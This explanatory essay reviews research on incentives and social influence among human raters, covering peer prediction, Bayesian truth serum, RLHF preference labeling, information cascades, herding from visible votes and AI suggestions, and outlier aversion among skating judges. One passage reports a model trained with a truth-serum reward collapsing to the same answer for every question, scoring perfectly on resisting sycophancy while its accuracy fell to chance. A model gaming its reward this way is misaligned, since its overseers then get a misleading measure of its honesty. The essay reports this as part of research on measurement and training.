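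The researchers then removed the advantage of always agreeing. In treatment 3, a player whose three partners all said the same thing earned more by saying the opposite. The players could still have coordinated if three always said one thing and the fourth always said the other, but fewer than 5% of games did this. More than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. In treatment 4, always agreeing was stable but paid only $0.15. Fewer than 2% of games settled on "always M&M's", and none on "always gummy bears". Even so, 26% of players were always saying "M&M's" by the end, perhaps because the largest payment in the table was for an M&M's claim.

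The absence of honest games in treatments 3 and 4 overstates how dishonest players were, because a game counted as honest only if all four players were honest. Even if each player had a two-thirds chance of being honest, as in treatment 5, only about 20% of groups of four would be entirely honest. Comparing individual players is fairer, and the difference is still very large. The share who were honest throughout was 20% in treatment 3 and 16% in treatment 4, against 67% with flat pay in treatment 5.

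### How the researchers identified strategies

A single claim rarely reveals a player's strategy. Someone who gets M&M's and says so may be honest, or may say "M&M's" every time. Gao and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each player follows one of a few unseen strategies and occasionally switches. It describes each strategy by two numbers: the probability of saying "M&M's" after getting M&M's, and the probability of saying it after getting gummy bears. Perfect honesty is (1, 0), and always saying "M&M's" is (1, 1).

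The researchers did not specify these strategies in advance. In treatment 1 the model found one at (0.99, 0.04) and another at (1.00, 0.99), along with a rough version of "always gummy bears" and a mixture. The researchers then calculated the most likely sequence of strategies for each player. A simpler method, checking whether everyone's claims fitted one equilibrium from at least five rounds before the end, gave almost the same results. The model assumes that players switch strategies independently of what the others do, so it can't show who led whom to "always M&M's".

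### Why honesty was easy in this game

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behavior. Honesty took almost no effort in their game, because players only had to report the candy on the screen. A rater comparing two long chatbot answers has to read them first, and flat pay doesn't reward reading. A client might accept some coordination among raters if peer prediction gets them to read the answers.

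There is some evidence for this trade. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022), whose experiment Lehmann reviews, asked people to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one. Before answering, participants could do an extra, unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box. Some received flat pay, some were paid for the right answer, and some in effect bet on how many other people would give a particular answer. The researchers explained the payoffs in full. Those who bet did the extra task more often than those with flat pay, but less often than those paid for being right.

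The candy players also had unusually good conditions for coordinating, because they stayed with the same partners for at least 20 rounds and saw a summary of what those partners had claimed. Raters who work alone on different items and never see each other's labels would find it much harder to settle on a shared answer without an obvious focal point. Players in treatment 5 got flat pay and also saw nobody else's claims, so we can't tell how much of the difference between them and the other players came from the money and how much from seeing other people's claims.

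### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Drazen Prelec proposed a different rule in 2004 and called it Bayesian truth serum. It asks each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), used this version of the score for a rater who gives answer *k*:

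$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer *k*, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this rater's own prediction for answer *j*. The first part is positive if the answer is more common than raters predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

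Suppose 100 raters compare the two goldfish poems, and all predict that 80% will choose the couplets. Only 70 do, and the other 30 choose the looser poem. The first part of the score is then ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 for the couplets and ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for the looser poem. Everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction. The minority scores higher, although it would have earned less under an ordinary matching bonus.

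Raters can't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly common. But people who hold a view tend to think it is more widespread than people who disagree with it think it is. Someone who likes the looser poem should therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate its support, which makes choosing it the better bet. This argument holds only for a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and are otherwise honest. Lehmann points out that in existing datasets, people often start with very different beliefs.

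Under truth serum, raters earn nothing by all giving the same answer. If all 100 choose the couplets and all predict this, each scores ln(1/1) = 0. But when the two parts of the score are weighted equally, as here, the group's scores always add up to zero, so raters as a group earn no more by being honest than by all agreeing.

### What the field tests tested

Frank and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times in private and report the results, and paid them a cent for each reported head. Honest reports would be about 50% tails. The 2,032 workers in the comparison group reported 43% tails. Another 1,822 workers read that researchers at MIT had helped develop an algorithm for detecting truthful answers, and that the top third of scorers would get an extra 50 cents. This group reported 47% tails, so the message and bonus removed more than half of the shortfall from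 50%.

The researchers kept the formula secret from the workers in case people exploited it. In a similar experiment with dice, one group read the message and another also saw the current score next to each option. Both groups were more honest than the comparison group, but seeing the scores did not significantly improve honesty further.

Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and compares it to a psychology trick in which experimenters tell people they are connected to a lie detector. If participants believe the message, it doesn't matter whether the researchers calculate any scores. Lehmann finds that the method makes answers slightly but reliably more accurate. Paying only the top third creates another problem, because the best strategy for finishing near the top may differ from the best strategy for getting the highest average score.

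An experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) comes closer to testing the scoring itself. Participants said which names they recognized from a list that included some invented ones. The researchers showed them their scores after each question but did not tell them that honest answers would earn more. As the survey went on, participants claimed to recognize fewer of the invented names. Lehmann counts this as weak evidence that people can learn from the scores to be more truthful.

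*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested incentives on a task closer to rating work than flipping coins or recognizing names. Online workers judged the quality of content under several incentive schemes, one of which used a description of Bayesian truth serum. According to Lehmann, workers under that scheme were more accurate than those paid directly for accuracy, and the difference was highly significant.

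This seems to conflict with the candy experiment, where peer-based pay made people much less honest. But the candy players had a table showing what each combination of claims would earn, and 20 or more rounds to exploit it. Shaw, Horton and Chen's workers had a message saying that honest answers would pay best. Together, the experiments suggest that workers respond to what they believe about a payment formula, but they don't show that one formula is better than another. A client who relies on a reassuring message therefore depends on raters continuing to believe it after months on the job.

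Most of these tests gave people another reason to lie, such as a cent for each head they reported. They show that a warning can reduce that kind of lying, but not that it would persuade a rater who prefers the looser poem to choose it when everyone else will probably choose the couplets.

### Subtracting agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced multi-task scoring in 2013. It uses the fact that raters usually judge many items, and it does not ask them for predictions. A rater gains when they agree with a colleague on the same item, and loses when their answer on one item matches the colleague's answer on a different item.

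With the candy probabilities, two honest players at the same house make the same claim with probability 0.265 + 0.365 = 0.63. At different, unrelated houses, they match only by coincidence, with probability (0.45 × 0.45) + (0.55 × 0.55) = 0.505. Honest players therefore score 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 on average. Players who always say "M&M's" match every time in both comparisons and score 1 − 1 = 0. Players who always say the opposite of what they got would also score 0.125, because the score depends only on whether claims match, but raters seem unlikely to do this by accident.

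This is the same subtraction as in the numerator of Cohen's kappa, and it has the same weakness. The two raters in the kappa example who always clicked on the longer response would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while honest raters who agree on 70% of pairs would score 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The proofs that honesty pays best assume that each rater has one private impression of the item and decides how to report it. They don't cover raters who can all see a second clue, such as length, and base their reports on that instead.

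Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested a version of multi-task scoring called correlated agreement on 891 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers spent a week forecasting 18 events, such as soccer results and the price of Bitcoin. Some received daily payments based on other workers' forecasts, and others received a final payment based on what happened. A third group received both payments, and a fourth received the final payment plus a daily message with their rank on the peer-based score.

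Daily peer-based payments led people to return and update their forecasts more often. But the most accurate groups were generally those whose pay depended only on the actual outcome, with or without the daily ranking. This comparison is hard to interpret because Lehmann notes that the average error in every group was worse than a random guesser's, and no payment rule can get good answers from participants who know almost nothing about a question.

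Lehmann concludes that the evidence for all these rules is "sparse and generally weak", and that it is too early to recommend them for science, policy or business. He argues that they should be compared with simply asking people, which often works well. He blames the lack of evidence largely on the rules' complexity, since a rule that people don't understand can affect them only through what they are told about it. The candy game avoided that problem, but its players used their understanding to coordinate. The marble experiment is more hopeful, because its participants knew how the payoffs worked and still did more to find out the truth.

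### Paying for preference labels

Pairwise comparisons of the kind that RLHF uses create an extra difficulty for multi-task scoring. The usual versions assume that all the tasks are alike, but comparisons that share a response are linked. If poem A beats poem B, and B beats poem C, then A will probably beat C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this into a payment rule:

1. Rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A.
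2. Rater 1 gains 2 points if raters 1 and 2 both choose the first poem in their pair, or both choose the second.
3. Rater 1 loses 2 points if raters 1 and 3 do so.

A rater who prefers A to B has some evidence that A is good and B is poor. C is then more likely to beat B than to beat A, so the rater should expect to match rater 2 more often than rater 3. Raters who always choose the first poem gain 2 points and lose 2, for a net score of zero.

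Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data by calculating what 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi would have earned. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with only about half if they had answered at random. The rule can therefore distinguish real preferences from random answers, but nobody in the study chose an answer knowing that it would affect their pay.

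A shared cue is again harder to deal with. If all three raters choose the longer poem, rater 1 earns 2 points when C is between A and B in length, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.67. If honest raters share an underlying ranking but each comparison has an independent 20% chance of going against it, they would average only 0.24. The rule rewards choices that fit together in a consistent order, and choices based on length always do.

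The rule also assumes that raters have broadly similar tastes. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for the quality of chatbot answers but not for politics. In their example, some phone buyers want the newest technology while others want something cheap and reliable. A rater from one group who is scored against two from the other may earn more by misreporting. The same could happen with the goldfish poems if some raters care about rhyme and others about jokes.

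Another approach avoids comparing raters with each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suggest giving raters some of the same pairs twice and basing their pay on how often they repeat their choice. In their model, a careless rater flips a coin. If a rater pays attention to a share η of the pairs, and δ measures how unstable their attentive choices are, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

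$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With δ at 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats 95% of choices, one who pays attention to 80% of pairs repeats 86%, and one who always chooses at random repeats 50%. Nobody loses money for having unusual tastes, which removes the direct reward for giving the expected answer. The method detects random clicking, but its model doesn't account for raters who pay close attention to the wrong question, such as those who always guess what the majority will say or always click on the longer response, and who can be perfectly consistent.

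Clients can also pay for correct answers to gold questions, which are test items with answers fixed in advance. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), raters recruited through Prolific judged nine pairs of responses, two of them gold questions, and earned a bonus of half their base pay if they got both gold questions right. The researchers chose gold pairs for which a reward model gave one response a probability above 0.9999. On pairs this clear, a rater's own judgment almost certainly matches the expected answer, so the bonus rewards attention but can't show which of the two a rater reports in close cases.

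*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes financial incentives for truthful feedback as often impractical and instead proposes a training method meant to withstand strategic raters.

Chatbots have also given crowd workers a new shared cue. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), which builds on peer prediction to assess crowd workers' data, cites an estimate that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to cheat on a summarizing task. Two raters who paste the same pair of responses into the same chatbot will often get the same answer. Because that answer will vary from pair to pair, ordinary multi-task scoring would reward them as if they had read the responses carefully.

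### Using peer prediction to train models

Researchers have started to apply these rules to the models' own answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction scores to evaluate and train language models. The method assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and the paper identifies this assumption as the biggest obstacle to using it. The paper also offers a proof that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make up for differences in belief.

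*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses Bayesian truth serum to make a model less likely to change its answer to please a user. The model answers each true/false question 64 times, each time also predicting how people would answer. The truth serum score, calculated within that group of responses, replaces human preference labels as the reward. After training, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

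Training a model with the formula doesn't require explaining it, because the training procedure adjusts the model to earn higher scores whether or not anyone understands them. Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four peer-based rules, and only the two that give higher scores to rarer answers reduced sycophancy. They suggest that rewarding rarer answers may be why the method works, but treat this as a conjecture because they tested only four rules on one dataset.

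But two of their training runs ended with the model giving the same answer to everything. Under truth serum, complete agreement earns nothing if everyone predicts it, but the model can earn a reward on the way there, while the answer is more common than predicted. If 95% of responses are "true" and the average prediction is still 80%, answering "true" earns ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17. Once all the responses agree and the predictions match, every response earns the same reward, so nothing in the training procedure pushes the model away from that answer.

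A model in this state never changes its answer under pressure, so it gets a perfect score for resisting sycophancy. The researchers could detect the failure because accuracy fell to about 50% on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements. That check requires an answer key, which a client collecting opinions about poems doesn't have.

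## What happens when people see earlier answers

The candy experiment did not separate the effect of seeing other players' claims from the effect of being paid to match them. People may follow answers they have seen even when they gain nothing by matching them. If four colleagues have marked a chatbot's answer as containing an error and you found none, you might reasonably suspect that you missed it.

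In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, people who choose one after another reasonably ignore their own evidence because the earlier choices outweigh it. Banerjee published a theory of it in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Each person in a cascade wants only to be right, not to agree with others, and uses the earlier choices as clues.

### The urn experiment

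Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Urn A held two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B held two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random without telling the participants which it was. Six participants then took turns drawing a ball, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Everyone heard the guesses, but nobody saw anyone else's ball. A correct guess earned $2, whatever the others had said.

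A single draw points to the right urn two times in three. Suppose the first two people both guess A and you, guessing third, draw a dark ball.

1. The first person had only their own ball to go on, so a guess of A means they drew a light one.
2. The second person probably drew a light ball too. With a dark ball, they would have had one clue for each urn, and we can assume that people in that position trust their own draw.
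3. You therefore have evidence of two light balls and one dark. Urn A produces two light draws and then a dark one with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. For urn B the probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27.

The urns were equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid \text{light, light, dark}) = \frac{4/27}{4/27 + 2/27} = \frac{2}{3}$$

You should guess A, even though your own ball is evidence for B. If you had drawn a light ball, you would also guess A, with 89% confidence. This result doesn't depend on the assumption in step 2. If people with one clue for each urn toss a coin instead, A still has a 56% chance of being right when you draw a dark ball.

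Since you guess A either way, the fourth person learns nothing about your ball from your guess. They are in the same position you were in, so they should also guess A, and so should everyone after them. Fifty people in a row could guess A based on only two draws.

In Anderson and Holt's main design, earlier guesses leaned far enough towards one urn for a cascade to be possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them (73%). Some groups settled on the wrong urn. In theory, this should happen fairly often, because the first two draws are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both correct with probability 4/9, so one in five matching pairs starts a cascade on the wrong urn. If the first two guesses differ, they cancel out, and the third person starts afresh with the same odds.

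Following a cascade is sensible for each person, because the cascade is right 80% of the time and one person's guess is right only 67% of the time. But it hides information from anyone who wants to learn from the whole group. If 101 people guessed without hearing each other, the majority guess would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If the same people guessed in sequence, they would do little better than 80%, because nearly all of them would follow earlier guesses instead of reporting their own draws.

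Cascades also break more easily than agreement in matching games. Suppose that after fifty guesses of A, someone shows everyone a dark ball. The public evidence is now two light balls and one dark, so the next person to draw a dark ball has equal evidence for A and B and may well say B. People who understand the situation know that the fifty guesses provide little evidence. In a game that pays for matching, fifty people saying A would be an excellent reason to say A, and one dark ball would change nothing. Hiding earlier answers prevents a cascade completely, but people who are paid to match can still coordinate on a focal point.

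The theory applies only when the question has a correct answer, as it does when a rater checks a sum or looks for factual errors. For the two goldfish poems, whether there is a correct answer depends on what the rater is asked. Earlier votes for the couplets are some evidence of which poem most people like, and perhaps of merits that a hasty reader missed, but they are hardly evidence of which poem this rater prefers. A rater who follows them when asked for a personal preference is answering a different question.

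### One planted vote on a news site

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people like something because others liked it or because it is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated the two in *Social influence bias* (*Science*, 2013) by adding votes at random. They ran a five-month experiment on a news site, similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down and can see the current score. Of the 101,281 comments in the experiment, some got one artificial up-vote as soon as they appeared, some got an artificial down-vote, and others got neither, for comparison.

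According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up. These comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, the difference can't be due to quality.

A planted down-vote had a weaker effect. It attracted some further down-votes, but also up-votes from users who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly. According to Taylor's (2013) blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the two reactions cancelled out in the long-run scores. Duncan Watts, who had earlier studied social influence in music downloads, suggested to MIT News that the site might have had a generally positive culture.

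Users of the site could also ignore a comment, so the result had two possible explanations. A planted vote might have changed people's opinions, or it might have drawn in voters who were more positive anyway. The researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign of the second explanation. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion accounts for at least a significant part of the effect.

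The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern. If people followed others mainly on matters of taste, for example, "fun" should have shown herding too.

Voters on a news site earned nothing for being right or for matching other voters, so neither the cascade theory nor the coordination game describes them well. They may have taken the score as a hint about quality, or felt more comfortable agreeing. Unlike these voters, paid raters have to answer, and in a pairwise comparison a vote for one response is automatically a vote against the other, so there may be no equivalent of the sympathetic up-vote. The experiment shows that a single visible vote can change later ones, but we can't tell from it how large the change would be in paid work.

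### A test that found no herding

Academic reviewers have more to lose from a careless opinion. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first person to speak sways the rest at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers there write their reviews separately, then read each other's reviews and the authors' reply, and discuss the paper online.

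The researchers selected 1,544 papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, chosen at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the most negative one to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Inviting both reviewers kept the mix of participants about the same, so only the order changed. The reviewers didn't know they were in an experiment.

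Many did as they were asked. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The reviewers who opened discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on the conference's six-point scale.

If people followed the opener, the first group should have had more acceptances. It had slightly fewer (21% against 25%), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer to 1 point more, so a positive opener is unlikely to have helped a paper by more than about 1 point. The average change in reviewers' scores was the same in both groups.

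This is fairly convincing evidence that the first speaker's opinion did not sway the other reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues offer two reasons why herding may not have appeared. Reviewing a paper is analytical work, which may leave less room for mental shortcuts. The reviewers had also already written down and defended a score, so they may have been anchored to their own opinions instead of the first speaker's. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Weisband (1992), in which first speakers chosen at random had much less influence than people who volunteered to go first. In earlier studies, the apparent influence of speaking first may have come from the confidence of the people who did so.

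But reviewers did move towards each other. Positive openers lowered their scores by 0.10 on average, negative openers raised theirs by 0.20, and the spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth in both groups. All the reviewers could read all the reviews before the discussion. The experiment varied the order of speaking but had no group of reviewers who never saw the others' opinions, so we can't tell how much of the convergence came from seeing other scores and how much from good arguments or the authors' reply.

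In an older study cited by Stelmakh and colleagues, Hofer and colleagues (2000) had pairs of doctors review the quality of hospital care and discuss their ratings. The two doctors in each pair agreed more after talking, but agreement between pairs who had reviewed the same care didn't improve. If discussion had helped each pair find the right answer, the pairs should have moved closer to each other too.

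### Showing raters other workers' labels

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, studied the effect of visible votes on paid labeling. Crowd workers judged whether a document was relevant to a search topic. Workers who saw only the topic and the document matched existing, independent labels from professional assessors about 80% of the time.

In one version, the screen also showed how many of ten earlier workers had called the document relevant. Eickhoff had made these numbers up. The higher the number, the more often workers chose "relevant", whether or not the document was. Low numbers had a slightly weaker effect in the opposite direction. Numbers from 4 to 6 had little or no effect.

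These workers had good reason to follow the vote totals if they believed them. When each worker is right 80% of the time and judges alone, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by four. A 6–4 split for "relevant" is a lead of two votes, which gives odds of 16 to 1. A worker who privately thinks the document is irrelevant should reduce those odds to 4 to 1 and still choose "relevant". The actual workers gave a 6–4 split far less weight than this. They may have been right, because the calculation fails if earlier workers had also seen a running total or if everyone finds the same documents confusing. The harm came from the false numbers, and in ordinary work the first few votes could produce a misleading total by accident.

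Eickhoff also compared workers who could see earlier votes with workers who couldn't. Even when the votes were hidden, workers agreed with the existing majority slightly more often as the number of votes grew. We would expect this from people judging separately, because a larger majority is more often right. When the votes were visible, agreement rose sharply. The gap between the two conditions directly measures herding. A client who had only the results from visible votes would see high agreement but couldn't tell how much of it came from herding.

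Another of Eickhoff's experiments shows a risk in the advice to have people commit to an answer first. Workers began by judging a document's relevance from three useless facts, such as its age and a meaningless "k-Index", and were right 49% of the time, about chance. When they then saw the document itself and could change their answer, their accuracy rose only to 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. That is about what we would get if 44% of the workers had kept their blind guess and the rest had started again. Writing down an answer may protect raters from other people's views, as it perhaps did for the ICML reviewers, but it also makes them less likely to correct a bad first answer when they see better evidence. Raters should therefore read the whole item before they commit.

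### Showing raters an AI's suggestion

Today the earlier answer often comes from a language model. In pre-annotation, a model labels the items and people check its work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects labels that depend on interpretation. Their 410 crowd workers read excerpts from recorded community conversations, most of them about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, and tagged each with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt. Some workers had no help, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, either listed under the text or already highlighted on the form.

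| Measure | Unaided raters | Raters who saw GPT-4's tags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least 3 of 5 raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that at least 4 of 5 raters also chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's tags that all 5 raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the raters' majority labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that are in the answer key with the share of the key's tags that the model found. GPT-4's tags were the same in both columns, and its score rose by 0.32 because the answer key had changed to match more of them. The open model Llama 3.1 gained about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when its suggestions had influenced the key.

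The pre-highlighted form led to unanimous choices most often, with 38% of GPT-4's tags chosen by all five raters. The suggestions did not save time, but they made people more confident in their answers. Raters with and without help were about equally likely to fail the questions that checked whether they understood the task.

A researcher could easily have drawn a different conclusion about the community depending on which labels they used. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated in the unaided labels, with 4 occurrences. In the labels from people who saw GPT-4's list, it tied for second place with 19.

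We can't say that the assisted labels were worse, because the excerpts have no official answers and GPT-4 may have spotted themes that tired readers overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues claim only that the labels became more like the model's, and that agreement between raters who saw the same suggestions isn't good evidence of reliability.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The task had right answers, which makes mistakes easier to see. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, so they could decide which ones were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether accuracy earned a bonus.

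People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure, probably because saying "correct" was less work. Respect for the AI or a wish to agree probably had little to do with it. The bonus had no consistent effect, and three bad suggestions at the start did little to make people more careful later. People's attitudes to AI best predicted how well they did, with skeptics catching more of the errors. The researchers had measured those attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, so a bad experience with the task can't have caused them, though skeptics may differ from other people in ways the survey missed.

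Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. Suggestions can help when they are good. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggested labels agreed more with each other and were more accurate. They accepted around 70% of the suggestions, a share that hardly changed between the first round and the second, and they corrected many of the model's errors. The steady rate suggests that the students weren't becoming lazier, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted labels they would have chosen on their own.

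### Two studies that found little harm

Two recent dataset papers report that AI suggestions hardly distort labels, but both rely on measures that could miss the distortion.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a collection of hateful and harmless posts that combine text with images. Raters had worked with hints from a model, so the researchers asked the same raters to label 500 new posts without any. Agreement was almost the same, with a kappa of 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. After the researchers filtered the labels, kappa was 0.94 in both cases. They conclude that the hints had a negligible effect.

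That conclusion is too strong, because two groups can have the same kappa while choosing different labels. The raters also labeled different posts with and without hints, and they had already learned from the hints how the model tended to classify posts. A better test would randomly show or withhold hints on the same posts and count how often the raters choose the model's label.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) looks at people labeling events in ambiguous videos. Those who started from an AI's labels agreed with each other more than those without help (0.67 versus 0.62 on a chance-corrected scale). Their labels were no further from the consensus, which the researchers take as proof that the AI reduced random noise without changing the labels' meaning. But the consensus came from all six people who labeled each video, so if the AI shifted some of their labels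 in one direction, it also shifted the consensus that way.

The findings are less contradictory than they look. Agreement rose sharply among Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers, whose task was deliberately ambiguous, but modestly or not at all in the two dataset papers. Of the studies of AI suggestions, only Schroeder and colleagues' compared assisted labels with labels from separate, unaided raters on the same items, and it found a large shift. None of these experiments used pairs of chatbot responses, though choosing between two goldfish poems seems at least as open to suggestion as choosing a vaccination theme.

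### Which labeling arrangements expose raters

One question on a checklist for people who design crowd work, published in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), is whether workers get "some notion of other people's evaluation" of the items. The answers for common arrangements are below.

| Arrangement | What a rater sees before answering | Can the rater follow an earlier answer? |
|---|---|---|
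| Raters label separately and the client combines the results | The item | No |
| The screen shows a running total | Other raters' votes | Yes |
| A second rater checks the first rater's label | One earlier label | Yes |
| A model suggests or pre-fills the label | The model's answer | Yes, especially if disagreeing takes more work |
| Raters label separately, then discuss | The item at first, then everyone's answers | Only in the revised labels |
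| The client compares labels with a model's after collecting them | The item | No |

The usual RLHF comparison belongs in the first row. It moves to another row if the company shows the rater a suggested choice or an earlier rater's choice.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for identifying what kind of speaker produced a text, is an example of the last row. The project used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find texts where the model disagreed with existing labels, and people then relabeled those texts. The model influenced which texts were in the dataset, as the paper acknowledges, but the first raters could not see its answers.

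Separate labeling prevents herding only on the current item. When a reviewer returns a rater's work, the rater gets an idea of what the reviewer thinks of similar items and can use it to guess the expected answer on the next one. Raters can also get around separate labeling by asking a chatbot for a suggestion without the client knowing.

When discussion or AI help is worthwhile, a client can keep both the answer each rater first gave alone and the revised one. Comparing them shows how much raters changed their answers, and independently checking a sample of items can show whether the changes made the answers more accurate. When labels are pre-filled, raters give no separate first answer, so the client can instead leave the model's suggestion off a random tenth of the items and compare how often raters choose the model's label with and without seeing it.

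## Judges who are graded or paid by agreement with other judges

Figure skating judges score each performance separately, like raters who label without seeing anyone else's answers. But officials compare the scores afterwards, and a judge whose scores are often far from the rest of the panel's may be penalized. Judges therefore have a reason to guess what scores their colleagues will give.

At major figure skating events, up to nine judges score each part of a performance. The result is a trimmed mean, the average after dropping the highest and lowest scores. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, uses software to find anomalous scores. A commission of officials then decides whether each one was justified, and judges who make repeated errors can be sanctioned.

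New Zealand's skating federation flags a trainee judge's score for one component of a performance as "of concern" if it is more than 1.0 points from the average (NZIFSA, 2025). In the federation's worked example, the average for a component is 5.75 and Judge A gives 4.00, a gap of 1.75. The referee reviews flagged scores, so a flag alone doesn't mean the judge was wrong. But a judge who thinks the component deserves 4.00, and correctly guesses that the average will be 5.75, can avoid the review by giving 4.75.

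A simple model shows what this can do to a whole panel. Suppose a judge thinks a performance deserves a score of *t* and expects the others to average *m*. The judge dislikes misreporting and dislikes standing out, and so picks the score *s* that minimizes

$$(s - t)^2 + \lambda (s - m)^2$$

where λ is how much standing out matters compared with misreporting. The best choice is

$$s = \frac{t + \lambda m}{1 + \lambda}$$

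With λ at 0, the judge reports *t*. With λ at 1, the judge goes halfway to the expected average.

Now suppose a skater gives an outstanding performance. All nine judges think it deserves 9.0, but each expects the others to give 8.0 because the skater is little known. With λ at 1, they all give 8.5. Because the scores are identical, dropping the highest and lowest makes no difference, and the result is half a point lower than every judge thinks it should be.

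### Outlier aversion in figure skating

In *Extreme Sports Evaluation* (2004), Lee called this reluctance to stand out "outlier aversion bias" and looked for it in real competitions. The published version, *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007), uses scores from the 2001 to 2003 World Championships.

Lee first followed individual judges from one skater to the next. Required Elements' *Study* (2008) relays a newspaper report that judges tried to stay close to their colleagues, especially after differing widely from them on the previous skater. Some of this would happen even if every judge were honest, because an unusually large gap tends to be followed by a smaller one. Lee therefore used a dynamic panel model, a standard statistical method that can separate a judge's usual leaning from a reaction to the last score.

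After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the ISU stopped revealing which judge gave which score and began counting the scores of only a random selection of judges. Lee also used this rule change as evidence, and found that the spread of scores depended on how officials assessed the judges, as we would expect if judges worried about those assessments.

Lee concludes that judges adjust their scores to reach a target level of agreement, and that this causes "at least a 14 percent loss of information". If the judges' errors are independent and information means statistical precision, losing 14% would be like removing slightly more than one judge from a panel of nine. According to the newspaper report, Lee suggested that the best performers, like the skater who deserved 9.0, suffer most.

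Part of this could have a more innocent explanation. A judge whose score was far below everyone else's might decide that it was too harsh and correct the next one without thinking about assessments. Seeing colleagues' scores can affect judges even when no medals are at stake. Researchers randomly divided 23 certified Flemish gymnastics judges into panels and had them score videos of the same vaults. The scores varied less within panels whose members could see or hear each other's scores. Cheng and Gonzalez's *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating* describes a similar finding in synchronized swimming, where judges who knew their colleagues' scores deviated less from the average on later performances.

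The rule change is therefore the more useful evidence that judges cared about being assessed, but it isn't a clean test, because panels at major championships also grew from 9 judges to 14 (Zitzewitz 2012, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*). In Zitzewitz's data, the gap between the highest score and the middle one was larger after the change. Anonymous judges may have been less afraid to stand out, but a larger panel is also more likely to include an extreme score.

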